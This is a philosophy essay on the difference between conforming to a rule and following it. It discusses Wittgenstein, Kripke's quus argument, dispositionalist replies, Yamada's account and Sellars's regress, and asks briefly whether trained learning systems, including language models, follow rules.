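# Tacit and Explicit Rule-Following, and Whether Learning Systems Follow Rules

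## What it means to act on a rule, and the tests proposed for it

Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that occurs because of one, and ask how an observer could tell them apart. The two can look the same from the outside, as when three drivers stop at a red light. The first knows nothing of traffic law and stops because she finds the colour pretty. The second learnt to drive from an uncle and brakes when the light turns red, but could not state the law on red signals. The third sees the light, thinks of the traffic code and brakes.

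*Understanding "Rules"* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) uses two drivers who stop at red lights, one because she knows the traffic code and the other because she likes the colour, to separate behaviour that a rule guides from behaviour that a rule merely describes. On its account, "she stops because she knows the traffic rule" explains the stop by something in the driver, while "at a red light, she stops" only restates the pattern. This is right but incomplete, because the driver who likes the colour also stops because of something in her, namely her liking for it. She differs from the driver who knows the code because a full explanation of her stop need not mention the rule.

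A *rule* is a general standard of the form "in circumstances C, do A", which behaviour can meet or fail to meet. *Conforming* to a rule is doing what it requires, for any reason or none. All three drivers in the example conform. *Conscious following*, or explicit following, is acting on a rule that one has in mind and can state, as the driver with the code in mind does. *Tacit following* is acting as one does because of a rule that one has not stated and perhaps cannot state. The uncle's pupil may be following the rule tacitly, but the lessons may instead have left him with a bare reflex, with the law playing a part only in his uncle's thinking.

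Native speakers build sentences by a grammar that few of them could write down. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*, discusses reading aloud. Anyone who can read knows the alphabet, but a person reading from a page does not think about it. Hintikka thinks that Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work set most of the terms of this debate, looked for a case between following a rule wholly automatically and following it with the rule in mind, and had great trouble saying what happens in that case. Tacit following includes both the reader, who could recite the alphabet on request, and the native speaker, who could not recite her grammar.

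Merely conforming to a rule is very easy. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that whoever does A conforms to every rule of the form "if C, do A" in which C is true at the time. A driver who stops at a red light on a Tuesday while a dog is barking conforms to "stop at red lights", but also to "stop on Tuesdays", "stop when dogs bark", and endless other rules. Conforming does not require a mind either. A person who sweats in the heat conforms to the rule "sweat when hot", and a sugar cube conforms to the rule "if someone throws you into a glass of water, dissolve", but neither is following a rule. Yamada contrasts these with an employee who changes his password every three months because the company requires it, a woman who shakes hands with people she meets because that is the social norm, and a woman who drops her change into a jar whenever she passes it, out of habit. He counts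 all three as following a rule, even the habit, because the rule still helps explain what the person does, though one could object that a habit is too thin to count. To bring out what needs explaining, he adapts a question from Wittgenstein: if someone is following the rule to raise his arm every five seconds, what is left when one subtracts the fact that his arm goes up every five seconds?

### Rules, regularities and laws of nature

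A *regularity* is a pattern in behaviour, whatever produces it. People confuse regularities with rules partly because the same sentence can express either. "Drivers stop at red" can describe what drivers do or state what they must do. If a driver runs a red light, the description is false or needs a "mostly", but the rule is unchanged and the driver has broken it.

Yamada describes a patient who follows the rule to take a pill every six hours but, because her watch runs fast, takes one every five. She is following a rule that she repeatedly fails to conform to. This is the reverse of the sugar cube, which conforms to a rule it doesn't follow. An observer who had an accurate clock and didn't know about her watch would wrongly conclude that she was following a five-hour rule.

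The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) makes a similar point with numbers. If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and is following the rule "add 2", then 12, 14, 16 is a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is an incorrect one, regardless of which he would in fact write. Philosophers still disagree about how anything about a person could settle what accords with his rule.

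A law of nature is stronger than a regularity in observed behaviour because it also covers cases that nobody has observed and cases that never arise. Unlike a rule, though, it cannot be breached. If a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers would revise the law or look for an unseen body pulling on the planet; nobody would say that the planet had gone wrong. Planets are the stock example of things that laws describe but that do not use those laws to find their way. Hahn and Chater contrast them with taxpayers, who pay particular amounts because certain documents encode the law. They also point out that behaviour which merely fits a rule need not fit it by accident, as a planet's orbit shows. Conforming to a rule, however reliably, is therefore not enough to count as following it.

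Hahn and Chater use the word "rule" more narrowly, for a statement of a regularity that the agent carries inside it in a suitable format. By definition, then, following a rule in their sense requires an inner statement of it. In the wider sense given above, the standard may be found in a printed code, a group's practice, or someone's head, and the definition leaves open which of these a given agent needs.

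### Wittgenstein's list and the six tests

Half of the tests that philosophers have proposed go back to one short paragraph, section 82 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In the section before it, Wittgenstein remarks that philosophers often compare the use of words with games that have fixed rules, and warns that this does not entitle them to say that a speaker must be playing such a game. He then asks what he means by "the rule by which he proceeds", said of a man using words. He names three things it could be:

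- the hypothesis that satisfactorily describes the man's use of words, as others observe it;
- the rule that the man looks up when he uses signs;
- the rule that the man gives in reply when someone asks him what his rule is.

For the driver with the traffic code in mind, these all give the same rule, so it hardly matters which one we mean. They differ for the uncle's pupil. A hypothesis describes his driving well enough, but he looks nothing up and would give a muddled answer to the question. They can also conflict. A man may sincerely say that he always stops at red, while anyone watching him at three in the morning sees him slow down and roll through.

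Wittgenstein then considers a harder case, in which observation shows no clear rule and asking the man brings none to light. When asked what he understood by the name "N", the man gave a definition, but he was ready to withdraw and alter it. He does not know the rule himself. Wittgenstein first asks how one is to determine the rule the man is playing by, then replaces this with what he calls a better question, which is what meaning the phrase "the rule by which he proceeds" still has here. The change matters because to ask how to determine the rule is to assume that there is one and that it is hard to find, while the later question allows for the answer that there never was one.

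The next section of *Philosophical Investigations* illustrates this with people amusing themselves with a ball in a field. They start various games and leave many unfinished, throw the ball about aimlessly, and chase one another with it. An onlooker claims that this is all one ball game and that each throw follows fixed rules. With enough ingenuity, he could write down rules that fit every throw so far, but few people would accept that the players were following them. Wittgenstein adds that in some games the players make up or change the rules as they go along, so a game without clear rules may still involve something like a rule.

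A cognitive scientist may well object that the man with the shifting definition might have a rule in his brain that is too intricate for an observer to guess and that he cannot discover by reflection. Wittgenstein's list does not include such a rule, and section 82 does not argue that the list is complete. One of the main disagreements in the later literature is whether to add another item to it.

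Each item on the list gives a test. The describing hypothesis gives the *test of fit*, by which a rule is the agent's rule if it accurately describes the behaviour observed so far. This test is so lenient that all three drivers and the planets pass it.

The *test of prior formulation* comes from the rule that the man looks up. It requires that someone stated the rule before the action and that the statement helped to bring the action about. A few sections later, Wittgenstein describes a worker who receives a written sign, finds it in a table, looks at the picture of a building stone opposite, and carries out the order accordingly. Wittgenstein calls the table a rule that the worker follows. Hintikka reads him as having once required something of this kind for all genuine rule-following. On this reading, a concrete expression of the rule had to play a part in the process, because behaviour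 that merely accords with a rule could be the effect of a drill, and a person can be drilled without being aware of the rule. Hintikka also holds that Wittgenstein later gave up this requirement. Only one of the three drivers clearly passes the test, the one who thinks of the code.

The *test of recognition* is based on the rule an agent gives in reply to a question. The agent passes by stating the rule when asked, or by accepting it as its own when someone else states it. Counting acceptance goes a little beyond section 82 of *Philosophical Investigations*, but in section 75 Wittgenstein asks whether knowing what a game is without being able to say it is like having an unformulated definition that one would recognise on hearing it. He doubts this, because if somebody drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, since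 he had not wanted to draw one. The uncle's pupil may do better with traffic law, which already has a sharp boundary. If someone reads him the article, he will probably agree that it describes what he does, while the driver who likes the colour will be surprised to hear that there is a law.

Three more tests are not on the list. An agent passes the *test of prediction* if the rule reliably predicts what she will do, or would do, in new cases. The driver who stops at red lights because she likes the colour fails if she would also stop at a red shop sign, or would drive through a red light once she had tired of red.

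The *test of causal role* requires that something inside the agent correspond to the rule and explain the pattern in the agent's behaviour. Hahn and Chater's account of rule-guided behaviour is a version of this test.

The last test is *answerability to correction*. The rule must set a standard that the agent can fall short of, and the agent or the people around it must treat departures as mistakes. Wittgenstein observes in section 54 that someone who infers the rules of a game by watching it played, as one might infer a natural law, still has to tell the players' mistakes from correct play. He adds that the observer can do this by signs such as the way people correct a slip of the tongue, which even someone who does not know the language can recognise.

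### Learning systems as a hard case

The examples so far concern either people or things like planets and sugar cubes, which nobody takes for rule-followers. It is harder to say whether a learning system follows rules. Consider a program that operates a car's brake using pictures from a camera. A large collection of numbers inside the program, its *parameters*, help determine whether it brakes when it receives a given picture. At first these numbers are arbitrary, and so is the program's braking. Its engineers choose an *objective*, a quantity they want to increase or decrease. This could be the number of recorded street scenes in which the program does what a careful driver did. After each trial, a fixed procedure called the *update rule* changes the parameters slightly in a direction that should improve the objective. After many trials, the car stops at red lights. The resulting pattern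 in the program's behaviour is the *learned regularity*. Large language models, the programs behind present-day chatbots, are produced by the same general kind of process, with text instead of street scenes and far more parameters.

Nobody wrote "stop at red" into this program. The engineers wrote the update rule, but it specifies only how to change numbers, and the same procedure could train a program to sort fruit. The program therefore differs from the driver who has the code in mind. It also differs from a planet, because the engineers adjusted it until it showed the pattern they wanted, whereas no one adjusted the planet until it moved in an ellipse. During training the engineers counted every other output as an error, but it is much less clear whether those outputs were errors by any standard of the program's own. The rule the engineers had in mind also may not be the one that best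 describes the result. If the careful drivers in the recordings usually had another car in front of them at the lights, a program that had learnt to stop when the car ahead stops would have done well on most of the scenes.

The closest human case is the uncle's pupil, whose behaviour someone else also shaped without giving him a statement of the law. But the pupil can listen to the law and say whether he goes by it, which the braking program cannot do. A language model can produce an answer, but it is then unclear how much that answer counts as evidence. Researchers in the 1990s already disagreed about whether much simpler systems had rules. Hahn and Chater cite some who held that trained networks clearly have no rules and others who called that a false rumour. Hahn and Chater attribute much of the disagreement to confusion about what having a rule would be.

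## Fit and prediction as tests of rule-following

Suppose someone shows a man numbered cards, and he answers each with a number. For 1 he says 2, for 2 he says 4, and for 3 he says 6. The rule "double it" fits all three answers. So does the rule "2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)", where x is the number on the card, because the product at the end is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so "double it" gives 8 and the longer rule gives 14.

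Multiplying the product by different constants gives endlessly many further rules. Using half the product gives 11 at x = 4, and using minus half gives 5, so the first three answers are consistent with any answer to the fourth card. If the man then says 8, that rules out all these rivals, but 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all four answers and gives 34 for the fifth card, where doubling gives 10. The same construction works for any number of cards. Yamada's remark that every action conforms to endlessly many rules therefore holds for a long record of actions as well as for a single one. If fit were enough, the man would be following all of these rules at once, even though they give different answers to the next card.

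Perfect fit is not necessary for following a rule either. Yamada's patient with the fast watch is following a six-hour rule for her pills, though her record fits a five-hour rule exactly and the six-hour rule not at all. In a similar case from Yamada, a man whose rule is to brush his teeth at 11 p.m. brushes them at 10 because summer time has just ended and he forgot to change his clock. Yamada calls following a rule in this sense "observing" it, and observing a rule does not imply success. The rule explains what the man does only in combination with other facts, here his unchanged clock, and the same combination explains why he fails.

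### From fit to prediction

The test of prediction is stricter than the test of fit because it covers new cases. If the man with the cards is doubling, he will say 8, not 14, when the next card is a 4. Even if nobody ever shows him a 4, it may still be true that he would have said 8.

*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) illustrates the advantage of this with an invented word, "karatakai", which people use for the colour of a certain fruit when it is ripe. Suppose they come across a shade none of them has seen before. Their past use of the word does not settle whether the new shade counts as karatakai. But each time they used the word, they also had countless tendencies they had no occasion to show, including a tendency to apply the word to this shade or to withhold it. Philosophers call such tendencies *dispositions*. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to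 break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it.

Dispositions also help distinguish between rules that fit the same past behavior. Yamada describes an employee who changes his password whenever he receives an automatic alert. Unknown to him, the system makes a log entry each time it sends an alert, so he also conforms to the rule "change your password whenever the system makes a log entry". His past behavior fits both rules. But if the logging stopped and the alerts continued, he would presumably keep changing his password. Similarly, the driver who stopped on a Tuesday while a dog was barking would also have stopped on a quiet Wednesday, which rules out "stop when dogs bark".

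Planets and sugar cubes still pass if the test is whether a rule predicts what they would do in situations that may never arise. The law of gravitation predicts where a planet would go if a star passed nearby, and a sugar cube would dissolve in any glass of water in Los Angeles, Bucharest or Shanghai, though it will never be put in most of them. The cube is also more predictable than any human being who follows a rule.

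On its own, the rule "She takes a pill every six hours" predicts the behaviour of the patient with the fast watch badly. If we add that she goes by a watch that gains an hour in every five, we correctly predict that she takes a pill every five hours. We also correctly predict that she will switch to six hours after somebody repairs the watch, which a five-hour rule would not predict. So we can use prediction to identify her rule, provided that we predict from the rule together with what she believes about the time.

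Predictions cannot distinguish between some rules, however. "Double the number" and "add the number to itself" give the same answer for every card that anyone could show. Rules like these, which differ in wording or in the procedure they suggest but always give the same answer, are *extensionally equivalent*. The philosopher W. V. Quine used this difficulty to challenge claims about which grammar a speaker follows.

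### Kripke's quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known argument against the idea that a person's dispositions determine which rule she is following. Kripke presents it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck" him, and does not fully endorse it.

He imagines a person who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. The figure is arbitrary, but since everyone has done only finitely many sums, some limit of this kind exists for everyone. She now faces 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. What he disputes is that she has been using the sign "+" for addition. Perhaps she has always used it for another function, which Kripke calls *quaddition* or "quus". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out, the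 definition has two parts:

- if x and y are both smaller than 57, x quus y is the sum of x and y;
- in all other cases, x quus y is 5.

All her previous answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, then 5 is the answer that follows the rule she had been using, and by saying 125 she has changed her rule without noticing.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is wild and no doubt false. The sceptic argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and he asks what that fact is. He lets her assume that her memory is perfect and cite any fact about her mind or her past behaviour. She can't settle the matter by saying that she learnt to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, because the sceptic can ask how she knows that by "count" she meant counting. Kripke has the sceptic reject about ten kinds of candidate, including mental images and the workings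 of calculating machines. If nothing made it true in the past that she meant plus, then nothing makes it true now, and the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word.

Quus resembles the longer rule for the cards, since both agree with the ordinary rule on every case so far and differ from it afterwards. But the card example concerned what an observer can find out, and the man himself could have known all along that he was doubling. Kripke's sceptic grants that we have all the evidence, and denies that there is any further fact about which rule the person was following.

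The test of prediction suggests a good reply. If someone had asked her last year for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. That was already true of her last year, though nobody asked, and it distinguishes plus from quus. On this view, which philosophers call *dispositionalism*, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum. Kripke spends more effort on this reply than on any other. He objects that dispositions are finite while the rule is not, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. (He has a third objection, from normativity, that facts about what someone will do never settle what she ought to do, and his own way out appeals to her agreement with a community.)

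### Whether dispositions reach far enough

Addition is defined for every pair of numbers, but most numbers are too long for anyone to read, let alone add, in a lifetime. Kripke therefore lets the sceptic redefine quus so that it agrees with plus whenever the numbers are small enough for a person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 otherwise. Every answer the person would ever give fits both functions.

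Kripke writes that the totality of a person's dispositions is finite. Yamada replies that if the objection is about the number of dispositions a finite creature can have, it is hard to take seriously, because even a sugar cube has a disposition to dissolve in this glass, in that glass, and so on without end. Guardo agrees that the number isn't the problem, since a person could have infinitely many dispositions involving "+" that still cover only a finite part of addition.

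Dispositionalists usually appeal to idealised conditions, saying that if the person lived long enough and had enough memory, she would give the sum of any two numbers, however large. Kripke replies that nobody has any idea what she would do if her brain were enlarged enough to add such numbers. She might go mad, or she might start to quadd. The dispositionalist could stipulate that the larger brain leaves her intentions about numbers unchanged and only enables her to carry them out. But then the dispositionalist assumes that she has a definite intention to add, which is what the sceptic asked the dispositionalist to explain.

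Simon Blackburn offers a defence meant to avoid assuming an enlarged brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the person with a glass that would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. We can credit the glass with this disposition because breaking there would be the same thing as breaking here. Likewise, we can credit the person with the answer she would reach by repeating often enough the procedures she uses on small numbers. Paul Boghossian replies that the comparison fails because the glass would still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could take in numbers too large for an ordinary brain would need one perhaps the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat the world's best chess players, but nobody takes this to show that she has the disposition to beat them.

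Boghossian is right about going from question to answer in one enormous step, but Jared Warren's 2020 defence of dispositionalism divides the process into small steps, which Guardo explains in detail. For small numbers, a person has a *simple* disposition to give the sum immediately. Most people have no such disposition for 1,091 + 2,906, but they have a *complex* one to add 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, then 0 and 9, then 1 and 2, and get 3,997. For numbers with trillions of digits, they have no complex disposition either, because they would die before finishing. But if someone shows a person the two digits in any single column and tells her what to carry from the column before, she is disposed to write the right digit and carry the right amount. The results for all the columns together make up the sum, and Warren says that she has a *composite* disposition to give it.

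The person already has each of the linked dispositions, so this does not require a larger brain or a longer life. Yamada had made much the same observation about a numeral printed in small type along the whole Great Wall of China. A person could start on the sum while looking through a straw that showed her one digit at a time, as long as she could remember what to carry and shift her gaze by one place. She has mastered a finite set of rules for single digits and a rule for stopping, and her failure to finish the sum is not evidence to the contrary.

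A sceptic can still ask why the columns should count. Suppose a speaker means a quus-like function that gives 5 for all numerals longer than the Great Wall. Given such a numeral, she would still pick up her pencil and start at the right-hand end, as someone who means plus would. The dispositionalist will say this is a reason to think she means plus, but the sceptic will say she means the quus-like function and is about to make a mistake. We can't reject the sceptic's description without some account of which dispositions are dispositions to make mistakes, and Warren himself accepts that the finitude problem, put this way, depends on the problem of error.

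Yamada accepts more of the objection than Blackburn or Warren does. He thinks we can't follow some rules that we understand perfectly well, such as "if you hear a sound of n hertz, emit electromagnetic waves of n times 10¹² hertz from your fingertips". It would be odd to say that a human being follows this rule but always fails to conform to it. If our bodies limit which rules we can follow, then "when you see two numerals with a plus sign between them, write down the numeral for their sum" is a bundle of infinitely many rules, one for each pair of numbers, and we can follow only those with fairly small numbers.

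He denies that this means we lack the idea of addition. We can understand a rule that we can't follow, as the example of the fingertips shows. We can also have the idea of a sum without being able to produce the numeral for every sum. The Romans had the idea, although their numerals could express only a limited range of numbers. Nobody could write out in a lifetime the largest number whose numeral would fit on the Great Wall, but Yamada correctly says that it is not prime, because its digits are all nines and it is therefore divisible by nine.

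This seems to me a reasonable account of what it takes to follow a rule, but it leaves much of the challenge from Kripke's sceptic about meaning unanswered. Yamada assumes that we understand the rule for sums, while the sceptic asks what makes it that rule that we understand. Yamada acknowledges that he is leaving the theory of meaning aside. He also remarks that we could never prove that someone is following the right rules for digits rather than "bent" ones, and that this should trouble us no more than our inability to prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. That is a fair reply to someone who doubts whether we have enough evidence, but it doesn't address the sceptic's question about what makes it one rule rather than another that we understand.

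### Dispositions to make mistakes

The problem of error arises with small numbers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down 8, adds 1 and 1, writes down 2, and answers 28. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if we infer her rule from her dispositions, we have to say that she is correctly following a different rule, on which 19 and 19 make 28. On a simple dispositional account, then, anyone who is disposed to make the same mistake every time is correctly following some other rule.

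Most dispositionalists reply that only dispositions in normal conditions count. In Warren's version, a person means addition by "+" if she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her thinking in general. For example, she isn't drunk, exhausted or badly hung over, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to correct sums tends towards zero as the number of questions grows. She may still slip now and then, as long as one could be nearly certain that she will give the sum in normal conditions.

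That accounts well for a tired bookkeeper who drops a digit, but less well for Smith, who makes her mistakes while sober and rested. Warren's definition seems to imply that Smith doesn't mean addition by "+". One could accept this and say that she has yet to learn what "+" means. But if she would recognize her mistake as soon as someone reminded her about carrying, it is hard to believe that she had been following her own private rule until then.

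The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that someone could have the disposition Warren describes and yet mean some quus-like function, in which case all her answers beyond a certain point would be wrong. To exclude this, Warren would have to include in his definition of normal situations that she means addition, which would make his account circular. I don't think the objection works as it stands. Warren claims that meaning addition consists in having this disposition. If he is right, no one can have the disposition and mean something else, so the objection assumes that he is wrong.

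One can fairly ask why this disposition should be the one that matters. Guardo develops this question, from brief remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi, into what he calls the Privilege Argument. People have many dispositions involving any word. Someone may be disposed to call red things red in daylight, and also to call white things red under certain lamps. Dispositionalists choose the daylight disposition and discount the other. They can't justify this choice by saying that the person uses the word correctly in daylight, because correct use depends on what "red" means, which the dispositions were supposed to explain. Guardo considers three ways to justify the choice and finds that none succeeds.

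If a person adds correctly when rested but drops digits when tired, we explain her tired answers by supposing that something interrupts the procedure she uses when rested. We don't explain her rested answers as interrupted versions of the tired ones. This asymmetry gives us some reason to treat the rested disposition as basic, without appealing to correctness. But it depends on what happens inside her when she adds, and her answers are only indirect evidence of that. It also doesn't help with Smith, whose procedure finishes without interruption.

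### Yamada's dispositional account

Yamada thinks both sides are mistaken about which dispositions a dispositional account needs. Kripke's problem of error rests on the assumption that following a rule would have to be a disposition to conform to it. Yamada's first alternative is that someone follows "if C, do A" if she would do A whenever it seemed to her that C. Such a person fails to conform when C is the case and she doesn't notice, unless something else moves her to do A. The patient with the watch is disposed to take a pill when it seems to her that six hours have passed, and she fails to conform to her rule even though this disposition works perfectly.

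Yamada calls this first version inadequate and improves it using the example of Phil, who is baking bread for the first time. A rule in his cookbook is to put the dough in a warmer place if it isn't rising properly. Phil thinks the dough isn't rising, so he moves it. If he had moved it only because he was fidgety, nobody would explain the move by the rule. So Phil follows the rule only if believing that the dough isn't rising would dispose him to move it. He can have this disposition even if something, such as a phone call, stops him from moving the dough.

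The belief alone isn't enough. If Phil didn't know how to tell whether dough is rising, he would move it at the right time only by luck. Similarly, a castaway may intend to jump three times if the President is in the White House, but decide whether the President is there by tossing a coin. If he jumps on a day when the President happens to be at home, the rule does not explain why he jumped. The agent's action has to respond in some regular way to whether C is the case, but it need not do so through a belief about C. Someone who raises her hand at a meeting because she wants to speak usually does so without forming the belief that she wants to speak.

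Yamada's last refinement uses Bassanio in *The Merchant of Venice*, who can marry Portia only if he picks the one box out of three that contains her portrait. Suppose that he decides on a whim that it is in the lead box, opens it, and is right. If he believed of any box that it held the portrait, he would open that box, and when he stands in front of the lead box, the portrait is indeed there. But he was lucky, and he did not open the box because it was the right one. Now suppose instead that he had found out where the portrait was, and that Portia heard of this and moved it. He then opens the wrong box, but this time he is following the rule to open the one with the portrait. Yamada takes the difference to lie in how the disposition came about, and ends with two conditions. A person follows the rule "if C, do A" only if:

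- some state of hers disposes her to do A, and does so because, when the disposition arose, her being in that state went together with C's being the case; and
- if she believed that C, the belief would dispose her to do A.

These conditions sort many cases well. Heat puts the body into a state that causes sweating because it goes with heat. But believing that it is over 90 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't make anyone sweat, so nobody follows the rule to sweat when hot. A sugar cube has no beliefs, so it doesn't follow rules either. A speaker of English uses a plural verb after a plural subject because some state of hers tracks plural subjects, and if she comes to believe that "police" is plural, that belief will tend to change her verb. She therefore meets the conditions for following a rule of grammar, even though she might have great trouble stating it. The conditions don't require her to have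 a statement of the rule in her head, and Yamada says that the relevant dispositions could simply be a matter of how her brain is wired.

Someone can also meet them without ever conforming. Yamada imagines a man in communist Czechoslovakia whose rule is to beat up any undercover agent he meets. He is surrounded by agents but suspects none of them, so he never hits anybody.

Yamada offers these conditions only as necessary, and he gives a case that may show they aren't sufficient. A person with a phobia of spiders feels fear when she sees one, and would feel fear if she believed one was near, so she seems to meet the conditions for the rule "if there is a spider nearby, feel fear". Yamada leaves open whether she is following that rule. I think the driver who stops at red lights because she finds the colour pretty is a more serious case. Her eyes are reliable about red, so a red light disposes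 her to stop, and believing that the light was red would have the same effect. By Yamada's conditions she may well be following the rule "if the light is red, stop", just as the driver who knows the law is. Yamada would probably not mind, since he means to cover mere habits and says his account can't distinguish a habit from a social norm. But this means the account separates rule-followers from sweating bodies and sugar cubes better than it separates a driver who stops because of the law from one who stops because she likes the colour.

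Yamada's account also handles only some kinds of error. It can accommodate the patient's misjudging the time and Phil's answering the telephone, but not Smith's mistake in addition. Smith correctly believes that she sees 19 + 19 but is disposed to write 28, so by Yamada's second condition she isn't following the rule to write down the sum. She may be following the rules for adding the digits in a column while lacking the rule for carrying. This is a sensible description of her, but accepting it means giving up the idea that she was trying to add and did it badly.

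An ordinary person who believes that someone has asked for 68 + 57 is disposed to write 125, so she isn't following quus as Kripke originally defined it. The redefined quus differs from plus only where the numbers are too large for her to follow either rule. Yamada accepts this because he thinks that rule-following may be rarer than we suppose. His account uses the notion of belief from the start, so it would not satisfy a philosopher who hoped to reduce meaning and belief to plain facts about behaviour. He sees no reason why an account of a kind of action should have to avoid that notion.

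### Whether the simplest rule wins

Almost anyone who sees the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) will say that the rule is doubling, and will explain that it is the simplest rule that fits. One might therefore define an agent's rule as the simplest one that fits its behaviour. This would rule out 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which also fits the three pairs. It would also rule out quus, because the definition of quus needs an "otherwise" clause.

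Choosing the simplest rule that fits a person's behaviour is hard to improve on as a way of guessing which rule they follow, partly because people do tend to follow simple rules. But even in ordinary cases, the simplest rule that fits may not be the one they follow. A clerk's price list might set 2 an item for orders of up to three items and a flat 5 for anything larger, so that he charges 2 for one item, 4 for two and 6 for three. If nobody has yet ordered more than three items, the simplest rule that fits his charges is "double the number of items", but he is already following the price list.

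The proposal can be revised to pick the simplest rule that fits everything a person would do, not just what they have done. This gives the right rule for the clerk, who would charge 5 for four items, but still gives the wrong one for Smith if she means to add. "Add each column and ignore what is left over" fits all her dispositions and is, if anything, simpler than addition. Simplicity also depends on which terms one starts from. Someone whose basic operation was 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) would have to define doubling as that operation minus (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), and would find doubling more complicated.

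Kripke mentions difficulties of this last kind, including the possibility that a Martian would find quus simpler than plus, but his main objection is that the appeal to simplicity misunderstands the sceptic. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses when each states a possible fact and we don't know which fact obtains. The sceptic denies that there is any fact about whether the person meant plus or quus. If the sceptic is right, these are not rival hypotheses, and it makes no sense to call one more probable because it is simpler. Kripke adds that when the person answers 125, she doesn't work out what she means by surveying her past sums and inferring that plus explains them best.

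Kripke is right about simplicity as evidence, but David Lewis, in a 1983 paper, gives it a different role. He thinks that some properties in the world are more *natural* than others, meaning that their instances really resemble one another more. He also thinks that part of what makes it true that someone means one thing rather than another is that the first is more natural. All cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Quadding is, as he puts it, "worse by a disjunction", and this makes it less eligible as something for a person to intend. On this view, naturalness helps to constitute the fact about what the person means, along with their use of the word and their dispositions, rather than helping us discover a fact that was already there. Kripke's complaint that simplicity can't create the facts it is used to choose between therefore doesn't apply directly to Lewis's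 view.

Lewis's use of naturalness to rule out quus isn't ad hoc, since he also needs naturalness for his account of the laws of nature. But Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both properties such as green, where it has to do with real similarity between things, and mathematical functions such as addition. It also isn't clear why a person should normally be an authority on what she means if that depends on how natural arithmetical functions are, since she has no special authority on their naturalness. Lewis's defenders could answer that people often know a thing without knowing what makes it so, as they know that they are in pain without knowing any neurology. That explains how she could know what she means without thinking about naturalness, but it doesn't yet explain why we should normally take her word for it when she says that she means plus.

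## Stating the rule first, and why not every rule can be followed that way

A cook with a recipe open on the counter leaves little doubt about which rule she is following. The rule was on the page before she weighed the flour, she read it, and she weighed out 500 grams because of what she had read. The test of prior formulation generalises from cases like hers. An agent passes it, for a given rule and a given act, if:

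- a statement of the rule exists before the act;
- the agent understands the statement; and
- the statement helps to produce the act.

The statement need not be on paper. Someone who silently resolves to eat nothing after nine has stated a rule to herself.

A man always leaves parties before eleven. When his sister remarks on it, he tells her that he never stays past eleven. This is true, and he may believe he has gone by this rule for years. But he first put it into words when he answered her, so none of his earlier departures passes the test. His next one may pass if he looks at the clock at half past ten and remembers what he told her.

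Following a stated rule also requires understanding it. Suppose a notice beside a swimming pool forbids running, but a visitor can't read the language it's written in. Its large red letters make her uneasy, so she slows to a walk. The notice was there first, it caused her to walk, and walking complies with it, but she isn't following the rule because she doesn't understand it.

The last condition excludes people who know a rule that plays no part in what they do. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, describes Nora, who has a hunch at the roulette table and bets all her money on 36. We can criticise her by the rule that one should believe things only on good evidence. She may well have heard of that rule and understood it, but it played no part in her decision to bet.

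Another of Boghossian's cases shows that the three conditions need tightening. His rule is to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as it arrives. He imagines that a malicious scientist accepts this rule and programs Boghossian's brain to answer emails immediately, as a zombie would. Boghossian then isn't following the rule, though his brain might be. Now suppose the scientist had also sent him the rule, and he had read it, understood it and thought it silly. A statement of the rule would exist, he would understand it, and it would help to produce his replies through the scientist's work. So we have to add that the statement must produce the act through the agent's own acceptance of the rule. As Boghossian puts it, the rule must serve as the agent's reason. It needn't be a good reason. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds, because she thinks black is due, is following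 a bad rule.

Habits are harder to classify. Two drivers can both recite the law on red lights, and both brake at one this morning while thinking about something else. The first learnt to drive by copying her mother and read the traffic code years later. She would have braked the same way without reading it, so she fails the test. The second learnt from the code and practised until she no longer had to think about it. She didn't use the statement of the rule this morning, but she wouldn't have the habit without it. She fails a strict version of the test, which requires the statement to be in use at the time, but passes a looser one, which also counts statements that gave rise to the habit.

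On the looser version, it might seem that all rule-following could still begin with a statement. Perhaps native speakers who can't state the rules of their grammar once learnt them from statements and have forgotten the statements.

### Sellars's regress

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), argued that this can't be how anyone learns a first language. He begins with a thesis that he finds plausible, that learning to use a language is learning to obey the rules for its expressions, and then gives what he calls an "obvious and devastating refutation" of it. The argument runs as follows:

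1. To learn a language is to learn to obey the rules for using its expressions.
2. To obey a rule, and not merely conform to it, one must understand a sentence that states it.
3. A rule for using a word has to mention that word, so the sentence that states the rule belongs to a language for talking about words, which logicians call a *metalanguage*.
4. So nobody can learn a language without already being able to use a metalanguage.
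5. The metalanguage is a language too, so its users must first have learnt a further language for talking about it, and so on without end.

The thesis is false as it stands, because children learn to talk without first learning an endless series of languages.

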